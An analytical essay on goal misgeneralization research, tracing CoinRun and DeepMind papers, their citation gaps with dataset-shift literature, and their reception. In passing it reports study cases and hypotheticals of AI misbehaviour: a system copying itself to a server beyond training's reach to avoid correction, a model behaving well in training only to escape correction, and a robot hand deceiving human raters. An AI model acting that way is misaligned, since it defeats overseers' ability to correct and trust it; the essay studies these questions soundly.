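### Where the list is richer

The papers differ in the last row of the table because the two teams wanted to discuss different things. The CoinRun team recommended more varied training and briefly mentioned invariant predictors. Shah and colleagues gave more space to possible remedies, and cited research on pretraining, ensembles, selective classification and inductive bias. Much of that research also concerns unfamiliar data, so counting only the classic papers they didn't cite would make their reading look narrower than it was.

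Pretraining means training a model on broad data before it learns a specific task. In CoinRun, a model that could already recognize coins might learn the intended goal more easily, though the reward would not require this.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, and disagreement among them can serve as a warning. Whether they disagree depends on inductive bias. If each of ten models independently has a 50% chance of learning the wrong rule, all ten will learn it about one time in a thousand. If the chance is 99%, all ten will learn it about 90% of the time, and the ensemble will agree on the wrong action. CoinRun looks more like the second case. Agents trained with different random seeds consistently ran to the right, so an ensemble of them would have given few warnings.

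Selective classification lets a model decline to answer when it is unsure. This resembles Shah and colleagues' suggestion that a system defer to people when the rules it has kept conflict. In the simplified CoinRun, the only rules are "at the coin" and "at the end of the level". A system that kept both would never ask for help in training, because both rules fit every training level. If the coin were somewhere other than the end in 90% of test levels, the system would ask for help in those levels.

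This is the same 0.9 that appeared as $D$ in Shai Ben-David's bound on test error, because both figures measure how often the two rules disagree on the test data. Researchers could therefore have used domain adaptation theory to estimate how often the proposed system would interrupt its users. These interruptions are the main practical objection to the system.

### Shifts that an agent causes itself

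In their introduction, Shah and colleagues claim to apply the idea of goal misgeneralization "for the first time" to cases in which the agent itself causes the distribution shift. The claim rests on their two grid worlds, the monster game and the tree-chopping game. In CoinRun and the mazes, the experimenters caused the shift by moving the coin or the cheese. In the monster game, the agent's shields removed the monsters, which made further shields useless, although the experimenters also contributed to the shift by lengthening the episodes. The tree-chopping game is a clearer example because the agent alone caused the shift.

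A made-up forest shows how this can happen. Suppose that $T$ trees grow back at a rate of

$$g(T) = 0.2\,T\left(1-\frac{T}{20}\right)$$

trees per step. Regrowth is fastest with ten trees standing, when it reaches one tree per step. An unskilled agent that can cut only one tree every two steps does no lasting damage, and the forest settles at about 17 trees. For that agent, "cut as fast as possible" and "cut as much as the forest can sustain" call for the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

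Once the agent can cut three trees every two steps, the goals lead to different behavior. An agent that cuts at full speed clears a forest of 20 trees in fewer than 40 steps, while one that keeps ten trees standing can cut one per step forever. The agent's competence causes the shift here, whereas in CoinRun it only survives the shift.

Dataset-shift terms still apply, but the type of shift depends on what $y$ means. If $y$ is the immediate reward, this is covariate shift, because a felled tree earns the same reward as before and only the mix of situations has changed. If $y$ is the total future reward, $P(y\mid x)$ changes too, because the value of felling a tree now depends on how fast the agent will cut later.

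The team was more modest about the idea in a companion post for the AI Alignment Forum, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, which credited Evan Hubinger with the point that continual learning does not by itself make a system safe. Whenever such a system acts, one can treat all its earlier experience as training and the present moment as the test. The post adds a hypothetical case in which the system copies itself to a server that the learning process cannot reach, so later training cannot correct it.

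Shah and colleagues first tried to show this with the monster game. They could not find a learning algorithm that worked in a never-ending version, where the agent typically did not even learn to collect shields, so they removed the shields and kept a simpler game, the tree game. In the revised ICML paper, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues also remark that in online reinforcement learning, "updating the policy leads to a shift in the training distribution", but they did not test an example of a wrong goal arising that way. Shah and colleagues therefore added a demonstration of a possibility that others had already seen.

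### The missing paper on auto-induced shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already given the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to shifts caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a news site's recommender changes its own audience if its recommendations drive away moderate readers. Snowy roads are an ordinary shift for a crash-prediction system trained in summer, because the snow would have fallen whatever the system did.

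Krueger and colleagues classified the loss of moderate readers as covariate shift and the change in what the remaining readers like as concept shift, two categories they took from older work by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. They also cited the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. A single reference to the Krueger paper would have connected both grid worlds to the established vocabulary.

Their own concern, however, was when a learner will exploit its influence on the data to raise its score in a way its designers did not want. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The designers want an agent that considers only the present, so it should defect every time.

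Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always ignored the future, as instructed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, although the reward and the instruction to ignore the future had not changed. Q-learning, another common method, failed even without population-based training, with the agent in three of five runs still cooperating 80–90% of the time.

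A similar effect appeared in a simulated news service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely removed the effect in the simple tests but did not work well in the news service.

These learners do well on the measure their designers chose, but in ways the designers don't want, which Krueger and colleagues call a specification problem. The tree-chopping agent does badly on its designers' measure because it pursues something else. Designers in reinforcement learning also usually want an agent to change its circumstances for the better, as a careful forester does. Krueger and colleagues therefore had not already applied the lens of goal misgeneralization, and the literal claim of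 Shah and colleagues still holds despite the omission.

The claim looks smaller beside the earlier work. When Krueger and colleagues introduced their term, they said they were "far from the first to study" the phenomenon. One of their examples comes from a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and others, in which pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the prediction of lower risk to justify lighter treatment, the prediction would become false. Spencer and colleagues had also described such feedback in imitation learning.

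The omission also leaves out a rival explanation of the tree game. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present, meaning that some behaviour would improve performance, from one that the learner pursues. A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks capacity or training, or by chance. On this account, the agent had an incentive to spare trees but too little experience of a thin forest to learn to do so. Incomplete learning would then explain the failure without reference to a wrong goal.

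Shah and colleagues also start from missing experience, but add that the agent had learned a goal, to chop trees as fast as possible. The agent's later recovery fits both accounts. To tell them apart, one could look for behaviour we would expect only if the agent had that goal, such as a long detour to reach the last standing tree when waiting would earn more reward.

### Performative prediction

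A related field studies predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. A traffic forecast can turn out wrong in the same way when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted jam. Three later scholars replied that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes, provided that outcomes vary continuously with forecasts.

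Juan Perdomo and others brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution $D(\theta)$ depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use, so the quantity to minimize becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on an example $z$. Changing $\theta$ now affects both the model's answers and the data on which they count. Someone who keeps retraining on the latest data may arrive at a model that is the best possible for the data it produces, while another model would have produced easier data. In the same way, an agent could settle into the best way to work a ruined forest, although a full one would have paid more.

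Shah and colleagues cite none of the work on performative prediction. The omission is less serious than that of Krueger and colleagues, because the field mainly concerns predictors and its branch on reinforcement learning was very young in 2022. But the field would have given them a precise way to describe an agent that makes its own test data. Its researchers have also had to answer the charge that they merely renamed an existing idea. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the subject as a distribution shift in response to a model's deployment, and denies that it is "merely a re-packaging of Goodhart's Law", the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

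### What changed between the versions

Shah and colleagues posted their paper on 4 October 2022 and a second version on 2 November. The revision corrected the author list and page numbers in the reference to the ICML paper, which now match the official proceedings record. It did not add citations to the five missing works on shifting data, the work by Krueger and colleagues, or the research on performative prediction.

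The correction is trivial, but it shows that someone went back to the bibliography after publication, and specifically to the entry for the paper that cites the missing works. They evidently did not consider the thin coverage of dataset shift an error that needed fixing, or nobody had persuaded them that it was.

### Innocent explanations

The paper's intended readers explain much of its choice of citations. The abstract opens with AI alignment, and on DeepMind's website Shah and colleagues presented the work as being about keeping advanced systems to their designers' goals, without mentioning dataset-shift research. The companion post appeared on a forum for alignment researchers. Those readers mainly needed to distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flawed reward, and a survey of covariate shift would have helped little with that.

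This explanation fits the "first time" claim less well. Auto-induced shift was a topic within AI safety. Jan Leike began his work on the 2020 paper while at DeepMind, and he and his co-authors thank DeepMind's safety team for feedback. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, had written *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) with Leike and others. This doesn't prove that anyone drafting the claim remembered the 2020 paper, but alignment readers were the most likely to find the reference useful.

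The team may also have relied on the ICML paper for background. Rohin Shah had advised the CoinRun team throughout its project, the two papers cite each other, and researchers who build on a recent paper often don't repeat its literature review. This would explain well why the DeepMind paper doesn't cite the book on dataset shift, the two papers on invariance, the article on shortcuts or the survey, all of which the ICML paper cites.

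This explanation works less well for the material that was new in the DeepMind paper. The CoinRun paper did not review research on medical images or on wolves and huskies, so the DeepMind paper could not rely on it for background on those cases. The CoinRun paper did cite Krueger and colleagues, but for a separate point, that a system might pursue the right objective by undesirable means. A reader who followed that reference would find the research on agent-caused shift only by accident.

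## How conferences, generalization researchers and online critics responded

When jbkjr and Langosco posted the CoinRun results in June 2021, they expected many forum readers to find the problem obvious already. They mainly wanted to convince other machine learning researchers, "especially those who study OOD robustness" (out-of-distribution robustness). They hoped CoinRun would do for wrong goals what CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, had done for flawed rewards. In that game, an agent rewarded for points had driven in circles to collect them and never finished the race. In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda said he thought the CoastRunners clip had worked because it was funny and easy to share, and he advised the team to cut its own videos to 5 or 10 seconds.

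### At the conferences

A month later, on 23 July 2021, Langosco and Sharkey presented their poster at ICML's online workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, which gave the team a chance to reach the researchers it wanted to reach. ICML (2021) listed anomaly detection, robustness to distribution shift and out-of-distribution generalization among the workshop's topics. The organizers also wanted work on causal mechanisms that could make systems more robust.

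The workshop had more than a hundred posters. Some dealt with covariate shift, domain adaptation or spurious correlations, and one tested invariant risk minimization on deep networks, but only five titles on the programme, including the team's own, mentioned reinforcement learning. In their abstract, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey said that the failure they described carried different risks from the robustness problems researchers usually considered. Like nearly all the other posters, their work was not selected for one of the six contributed talks.

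In July 2022, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues presented the revised paper at the main conference as a poster and a short spotlight talk. The conference filed it under eight subject labels, including robustness in deep learning, inverse reinforcement learning, and a combined label for fairness, equity, justice and safety. None mentions dataset shift, domain adaptation or causality. Three end in "Everything Else", perhaps because the paper did not fit the usual categories. But a paper about dataset shift could easily have received the robustness label too, so the labels are weak evidence of whether anyone thought the idea was new.

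No reviews of either goal misgeneralization paper appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer asked how the idea differed from dataset shift. ICML accepted the CoinRun paper, but its reviewers may have considered the failure new, or considered it old and still found the experiments worth publishing.

### The reception of a related paper

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, also relies on goal misgeneralization. It argues that future AI systems could learn goals that people do not want and irreversibly undermine human control. Ngo posted the first version on 30 August 2022, five weeks before the DeepMind paper appeared. ICML later rejected it, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference, published it in 2024.

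*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an essay about the Ngo paper, reports that the reviewers liked the paper but the chair overruled them and rejected it as "too speculative". That objection concerns predictions about future systems, not whether goal misgeneralization is a new idea. It also applies less to the CoinRun paper, whose main claims rested on experiments with existing agents. A note in the ICLR version of the Ngo paper describes the paper's contribution as mainly conceptual analysis of existing findings.

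The essay also makes a substantive criticism about how much harm a wrongly learned goal would do. Ngo and his co-authors use InstructGPT as an example of a goal that generalizes beyond its training. It was trained to follow instructions in English but also follows them in French, so it seems to have learned a more general goal of obedience. They warn that a system could also learn an unwanted proxy goal because of spurious correlations. The essay accepts this concern as apt but asks why the resulting goals would be broad enough to threaten civilization, since an AI that learned to run a shop slightly wrongly might do limited damage. Both sides take for granted that systems can learn the wrong goal from misleading data.

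Ngo had also published the argument on a forum, in *what misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*. The forum version describes an imaginary training process in three phases and makes goal misgeneralization the main problem of the third. A commenter wrote that the ICLR paper was, to their knowledge, the first accepted by a major machine learning conference to make a general case that misaligned AI is an existential risk. They added that Langosco's ICML paper had already done this "a little bit".

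Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, commented on the same post. She asked whether the dangers of the second phase would still arise if the reward in the first phase had no flaws. By the second phase, the system knows it is an AI in training and might behave well only to avoid correction. Krakovna pointed to an argument that a system that already had perfect proxies for the intended goal would not start deceiving anyone. Ngo replied that perfect proxies were very unlikely because the world is so big that the system would not know many things about it. His reply resembles the sceptic's explanation of CoinRun, although neither of them made the comparison.

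### Jacob Hilton and the two versions of CoinRun

The most detailed signed response to the CoinRun experiments came from Jacob Hilton, who had worked on generalization in reinforcement learning. He had helped create the Procgen benchmark and co-written *Understanding RL Vision*, an article about what an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels responds to. In his comment under the forum post, he accepted the main result, writing that there was "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

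His criticisms concerned the team's attempt to look inside the network. *Understanding RL Vision* had found a feature that appeared to detect coins and raised the value function's estimate of future reward. The CoinRun team applied the same tools to levels where the coin had moved. They found that the coin generally no longer raised the estimate, and that no feature clearly detected coins wherever they were.

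Hilton pointed out that CoinRun has two versions. The original shows grey squares in the top left corner of the screen, and the Procgen version does not. The team examined a network trained on the original, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version. The team had therefore changed both the coin's position and the squares, but attributed the result to the coin. Hilton told them that their observations were further from the training distribution than they may have realized.

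Any dataset-shift researcher might have made this objection, because the team changed $P(x)$ in two ways and meant to study only one. A test could separate the two changes by first removing the squares but leaving the coin at the end, then moving the coin but keeping the squares. Hilton noted that networks trained on both versions were available for this test. The objection does not undermine the finding that agents run past the coin, since the team trained and tested its own agents on versions of Procgen.

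Another of his points bears on whether the agent had the wrong goal or simply could not see the coin. Write $a$ for how strongly the coin feature responds to a picture, and $g$ for how much the critic's estimate rises for each unit of that response. The coin's contribution to the estimate is then roughly

$$\text{contribution} \approx a \times g$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a = 2$ and $g = 0.5$ when the coin is in its usual place, so its contribution is 1. When the coin moves, the contribution falls to 0.25. Perhaps $a$ has dropped to 0.5, which would mean that the network hardly recognizes the coin there. Or perhaps $a$ is still 2 but $g$ has dropped to 0.125, which would mean that the network recognizes the coin as well as before but assigns it less value.

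Failing to recognize the coin is closer to a missing capability, while failing to value it is closer to a wrong goal. Hilton thought both had probably happened and said it would be interesting to check. The answer would matter for the DeepMind definition, which requires the system to be capable of the intended goal. But it would not settle what the actor was pursuing, because the measurement is of the critic.

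Hilton also warned that the team's method could miss a coin feature that had weakened but still had some effect, because the team had used the altered levels both to choose the network's most important features and to measure their effects. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their effects on the altered ones.

Finally, he warned that the team interpreted each feature by looking at the images that activated it most strongly, which can be unrepresentative. In *Understanding RL Vision*, every example image for one feature contained a buzzsaw, but the network often used that feature for platforms without buzzsaws. Similarly, coins could appear in most of the images for a feature that barely depended on them.

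The tests in the conference version avoid several of these problems. The team could compare the critic's estimates across 950 images, or let the agent pass through the end wall, without identifying a coin feature.

### Other generalization researchers

Hilton's comment is unusual because signed public reactions from researchers on dataset shift, causal inference or domain generalization are rare. Their silence is poor evidence that they rejected the idea, since researchers seldom write publicly about papers they have no use for and usually just cite the ones they find useful.

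Researchers also tend to raise missing references in private. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) thank ten people for pointing out references or other work they had missed. One was Chelsea Finn, who had sat on the discussion panel at the 2021 workshop. Outsiders know about these suggestions only because of the acknowledgement, so someone could have sent either goal misgeneralization team a similar list without leaving a public trace.

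The ICML paper cites this survey, which first appeared under a slightly shorter title. The survey's lead author, Robert Kirk, also commented on a draft of the ICML paper. His forum profile describes him as a doctoral student at University College London who works on reinforcement learning, out-of-distribution robustness and safety. Like Kirk, David Krueger worked in both safety and generalization research, having studied risk extrapolation before he joined the CoinRun team. People like them were the most likely to notice a connection between the fields, but they were also more likely than most to discuss it informally with the authors.

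The Alignment Reading Group at Oregon State University also scheduled a discussion of the preprint and invited anyone interested in the reliability and safety of reinforcement learning systems. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who helped to organize the 2021 workshop, is at the same university. There is no public account of what the group thought of the paper.

### Shah's newsletter and the first forum readers

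Alignment researchers responded faster and more openly. Rohin Shah made the forum post the only highlight in an issue of his weekly Alignment Newsletter. He was glad that somebody had "finally" run the experiments, and he especially liked the CoinRun experiment because the agent had clearly kept its skills but lost its objective. Shah already believed the phenomenon was real and valued the experiments as examples of it. His short opinion did not discuss dataset shift. He worked at DeepMind but wrote the newsletter in a personal capacity.

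In the same issue, Shah summarized a companion post by Jack Koch and Langosco about two ways of describing the problem. One focuses on the system's internals, on the assumption that a capable system runs some kind of search guided by an explicit objective. The question is then whether that objective matches the one its designers trained on. The other focuses on behaviour, and the question is whether the system, in unfamiliar situations, will take competent and consequential actions that do not serve what people want.

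Shah strongly preferred to start from behaviour. He warned readers not to count his opinion as independent support, since Koch and Langosco had drawn their description partly from his talks, comments and conversations with them. Starting from behaviour brought the problem closer to research on generalization, because it makes no assumption about a search inside the network. It also fits the name "goal misgeneralization", which the ICML paper credits to him.

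On the behavioural view, designers must get the behaviour they want on the training distribution and ensure that the system does not behave catastrophically on any input. The second requirement resembles the worst-case standard in the 2021 preprint but is weaker, because a system can avoid catastrophe without doing well. For example, an agent that stops moving whenever a level looks strange would score nothing in CoinRun but still pass Shah's test.

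Adam Shimi, another commenter under the forum post, questioned how the team had interpreted its results. He noticed that as the team placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels, fewer agents ran past it but more died or got stuck. He guessed that a few randomly placed coins teach an agent that running right is not enough before it has the skill to do anything better, and he asked how one might test this. If he was right, correcting a wrong goal this way can make an agent less capable, at least for a while.

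Shimi also thought that the team's appeal to simplicity needed more care. The team had suggested that agents prefer moving right, or moving to the top right corner, because these are simple. But reaching the corner of a maze is much harder than running right. The relevant factor may be how much simpler the wrong goal is than the intended one. He suggested that the smaller this difference is, the fewer well-chosen examples might be needed to correct the goal. He found it interesting that CoinRun did not seem to fit this pattern, because the difference there looked large but a few randomly placed coins had largely fixed the failure.

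Shimi also wondered whether the agent in the keys-and-chests game wanted to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. If so, the agent would still value chests, and its mistake would be to act in the wrong order and waste effort. One could test this by checking whether the agent goes on to open every chest when it does not get stuck.

None of these comments accuses the team of merely rediscovering dataset shift. The one that comes closest is under Ngo's forum post, where a commenter wrote that weak versions of goal misgeneralization are "already happening all the time", both in toy experiments and in commercial systems that suffer from "training-serving skew". Engineers use that term when a model's data or processing differs between training and use by customers.

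The comparison is loose. Suppose a company trains a model to predict delivery times at three minutes per kilometre, but the finished app mistakenly gives it distances in miles. For a ten-kilometre trip, the model receives the number 6.2 and predicts about 19 minutes instead of 30. That is training-serving skew, but attributing a goal to the model does not help explain the error. A recommender that learned to pursue clicks because clicks once correlated with satisfaction would be a better match. The commenter's point was that researchers could study goal misgeneralization in existing systems but probably could not yet study systems with a high degree of awareness of their own situation, which is not a complaint about novelty.

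Another reader, commenting on the DeepMind team's companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, argued that systems can sometimes misgeneralize with surprising competence but usually do not. The commenter thought such failures occurred where a system's skills were reliable and its purpose was unclear, and expected language models to be an exception because their skills and purpose were so closely tied.

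The author who replied accepted the commenter's general conclusion for the systems of the time, but not for future ones, which would be more general and more competent. Neither the author nor the commenter had measured how often the failure happens. The team's experience partly supports the commenter, since the language model that made up facts in its summaries behaved oddly without pursuing a goal. But Gopher's output included requests for information it did not need, followed by correct answers, which suggests that language models can misgeneralize goals too.

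### The argument over the name

The sharpest public criticism came in 2023, when a critic on a forum for alignment researchers argued that the word "misgeneralization" made the problem sound too much like an ordinary failure to generalize. This was the opposite of the charge that the papers had relabelled a known problem.

The critic imagined two AI systems that both seem, during training, to be trying to make people happy. The first has a concept of happiness that matches ours in familiar cases but not in extreme ones, so once it is powerful enough, it keeps people permanently drugged. The second has a mixture of goals, none of which is making people happy, that happen to produce the right behaviour in training, but the balance between them breaks down when the system's circumstances change.

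On this view, the first system needs a better concept of happiness, while the second has to be made to care about happiness. The critic complained that some people conflated the two problems, and thought Ngo's paper did so under the term "goal misgeneralization".

The critic feared that readers would dismiss both problems as a lack of skill that progress would fix. A more capable system will better understand what people mean by happiness, but it can still pursue something else. The critic compared this to human evolution, an example the ICML team had also used. Natural selection never gave people the concept of genetic fitness as a goal, so those who invented contraception were not misapplying it.

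A co-author of the ICML paper replied that only the second system is an example of goal misgeneralization. If designers reward an agent for making people happy, and it does so by drugging them, it still scores well on its training reward, so the reward is at fault. Goal misgeneralization requires the agent to score poorly on the training reward. As far as the co-author could tell, Ngo's paper also used the term this way.

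Applying this rule takes more than watching the behaviour. The co-author conceded that the definition was "flawed in many ways" and gave two examples. An agent's goal may concern parts of the world that the training environment does not contain, so it may not be the same kind of thing as a reward function. Extending the reward function beyond the training distribution is also questionable. The co-author's only defence of the definition was that no alternative seemed to have smaller flaws.

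The second admission concerns a gap that dataset-shift researchers also face when training and test inputs do not overlap. In CoinRun, the game's code determines the reward in situations absent from training. When people supply the reward by rating a system's answers, there may be no such rule, so somebody has to decide what the raters would have said about a case they never saw.

The DeepMind team had struggled to distinguish goal misgeneralization from exploitation of a flawed reward when InstructGPT gave advice on robbing a grocery store. In their companion post, they suggested asking how the raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If the raters would have preferred a refusal, the advice is a case of goal misgeneralization. Otherwise, the model was exploiting a flawed reward. Because the behaviour is the same in both cases, the label depends on judgements that nobody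 recorded. The team expected such classification to become harder as systems and their training grew more complicated.

Ngo's forum post uses the word "goal" more narrowly than the ICML paper does. It defines a system's goals as the outcomes the system robustly represents as having high value. A system that goes straight from situations to actions, without representing outcomes, follows heuristics, and Ngo thought most systems of the time probably did this. If the CoinRun agent simply runs right and jumps over whatever is in the way, it has no goal in Ngo's sense. It could still meet the ICML definition, which depends only on behaviour and reward. Readers who used the term "goal misgeneralization" could therefore disagree about whether its best-known example involved a goal.

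Another participant in the forum debate disliked the prefix "mis-" because it implied that there was one natural, correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome that one merely did not like. Someone replied that when a programmer wants her software to do X and it does Y, she says it did the wrong thing, and everyone understands that she means wrong by her own plan. The objector agreed that the usage was not entirely wrong but still found it unhelpful, and admitted that people might take "malgeneralization" to mean malicious generalization.

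## How later papers cited dataset-shift research

After 2022, goal misgeneralization researchers borrowed more from dataset-shift research than they cited. They adopted methods such as anomaly detection and retraining with new random seeds, but three of the main follow-up papers cite neither the 2009 book on dataset shift nor the papers on invariance that the CoinRun team had cited.

These findings come from a selection of works that are free to read online. The selection covers follow-ups to the early experiments, proposed remedies, surveys, recent papers on language models that cite the early work, and research on causality and spurious correlations. It can show different ways of citing the early papers, but not how common each one is.

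### Underspecification in the first follow-ups

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (2023), Dorn, Alex and Krueger wrote that goal misgeneralization "often stems from underspecification". They also called it "relatively new", so they evidently saw no conflict between an old cause and a new problem. In their simple environment, the designers could explicitly tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no apparent reason. Dorn, Alex and Krueger suggested that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues at any moment. If so, it may be misleading to say that an agent has learned a single wrong goal.

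*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek, cited D'Amour and colleagues and used their test for underspecification, which retrains a system with only the random seed changed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze with the yellow gem and the red line.

They also found a weakness in the original maze experiment. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it, which makes a line vanish about half the time and a gem about 20% of the time. An agent that went to the yellow gem may therefore not have seen the red line. Most agents still preferred the gem when the objects were redrawn to stay visible, so the finding held. But the original 89% is weaker evidence than it looked.

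The new experiments suggest that the agents' choices depended on which colour channel they relied on, rather than on a preference for colour over shape. The agent receives the red, green and blue channels as three separate images, and a yellow line appears in both the red and the green one. When the test used a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose it over the yellow gem. Those agents had probably learned to find the line in the green image, while agents that relied on the red image went to the gem. Training did not determine which image an agent would rely on, so this varied with the random seed.

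This explanation is incomplete. In mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Another group of agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one image, yet about half of them later chose a yellow line over a red gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain. They thought one agent's circular colour preferences were almost surely a statistical artefact.

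Their study combines the older method with the newer distinction. They plotted each agent's preferences against its capability, measured by the number of steps it took to reach an object. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average and a random agent took 96, so an agent whose preference changed but that still took about 4 steps had misgeneralized competently.

Two other works from 2023 drew on more of the older field. A master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam treated goal misgeneralization as a direct consequence of causal confusion, a problem that de Haan and colleagues had described but the CoinRun team had not cited. It proposed describing tasks to agents in ordinary language, which is less ambiguous than a numerical reward. *CoinRun* (2023), which presents a remedy called ACE, cites surveys of domain generalization, domain adaptation and out-of-distribution generalization. It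 lists the out-of-distribution survey twice, in its 2021 and 2023 versions, which is one reason not to judge a paper's use of a field by counting references.

### A survey chapter on distribution shift

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by Ji and others, discusses goal misgeneralization in its chapter "Learning under Distribution Shift". The chapter cites much of the work that the early papers left out, including Peters and colleagues on invariant prediction and de Haan and colleagues on causal confusion. It uses the cow on green grass as a simple example of the failure, and presents invariant risk minimization, risk extrapolation and worst-case training as possible remedies.

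The survey also covers auto-induced distribution shift, which Shah and colleagues had not cited. Ji and others treat it as a separate failure in which the system changes the data in pursuit of reward, whereas in goal misgeneralization the training and test distributions are given. The tree-chopping agent fits neither category well, since it changed its own data while following a goal that reduced its reward.

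Later papers blurred some of the original distinctions. Ji and others write in one sentence that the *capabilities* learned in training fail to generalize, the opposite of the intended meaning, though they state the distinction correctly in the next sentence. They also discuss a robotic hand that fooled human raters into rewarding it by moving between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Under the ICML definition, this is a flawed reward, because the hand scored well on the feedback it trained on.

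The survey connects the two fields but doesn't test the connection. It illustrates risk extrapolation with a set of coloured images of digits, and it reports no experiment in which one of these methods stopped an agent from pursuing a wrong goal.

Shorter definitions from 2024 also moved towards dataset shift. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes goal misgeneralization as one case of misgeneralization, or failure to generalize under a change in distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) includes distributional shift in its definition but reverses the ICML team's condition that training be diverse. Under this definition, the failure requires either training that is not diverse enough or a misleading proxy, so the diversity condition becomes the ordinary problem of poor coverage.

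### Asking a mentor for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) called goal misgeneralization a "particularly severe risk of distribution shift". They tested whether an agent could notice that a situation was unfamiliar and ask for help. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and an expert on levels with the coin moved. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

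In the first tests, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its score, but it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

The team then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that fits the tightest possible sphere around representations of the training data. For a new observation $x$ with representation $\phi(x)$, the anomaly score depends on the distance from the centre $c$ of that sphere:

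$$s(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert$$

If the score exceeded a threshold, the agent asked for help. The detector worked better on the agent's internal features than on raw pictures, but it still only matched an agent that asked equally often but at random. Random requests probably did well because they came throughout the level, including before the agent had passed the coin.

To find out why the detector did so poorly, Trinh and colleagues trained two models directly on the altered levels to decide when the agent should request help. The first took the screen as input and triggered requests in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second took only the original agent's internal features as input and triggered requests in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. The team concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin.

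Jacob Hilton asked whether a CoinRun network fails to recognize a displaced coin or merely values it less. The result favours the first answer, but only indirectly, since the helper might have missed a weak signal. If the features do omit the coin, there is more reason to doubt that CoinRun meets the DeepMind definition. The omission would also explain why a standard detector failed, because no detector can find a change that is missing from its inputs.

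### The minimax regret paper

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* restates the problem most fully in terms of changing distributions. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and others published it at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference. Krueger was again a co-author, and so was Michael Dennis, who had helped introduce unsupervised environment design, in which an adversary keeps choosing training levels that the agent handles badly.

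The team sorted levels by whether they separate the proxy goal from the true one. If the cheese is in the corner of a maze, any agent that takes the best route to the corner also takes the best route to the cheese. The level is then non-distinguishing, because training on it never discourages the wrong goal. If the cheese is elsewhere, an agent can pursue the corner perfectly and still do badly. A level counts as distinguishing if an agent can lose more than some constant $C$ this way.

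Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. The team called this change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. In the original CoinRun experiment $\alpha$ was 0, and it rose to 0.02 when the ICML team randomized the coin's position in 2% of levels. The restatement is close to Shai Ben-David's theory of domain adaptation, which the team did not cite. If an agent can follow only two rules, and the distinguishing levels are those where the rules disagree, then the term $D$ in his bound on test error is $\beta - \alpha$.

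The team measured failure by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. If $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under goal $R$, its regret is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average reward and in practice stops within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it. If the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the agent can count as well trained, yet in deployment it may fall short of the best policy by more than $\beta C$.

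For example, if $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem proves only that such an agent is possible. Whether training produces it depends on inductive biases, which the team did not model.

The second theorem concerns an agent trained to make its worst-case expected regret as small as possible:

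$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$
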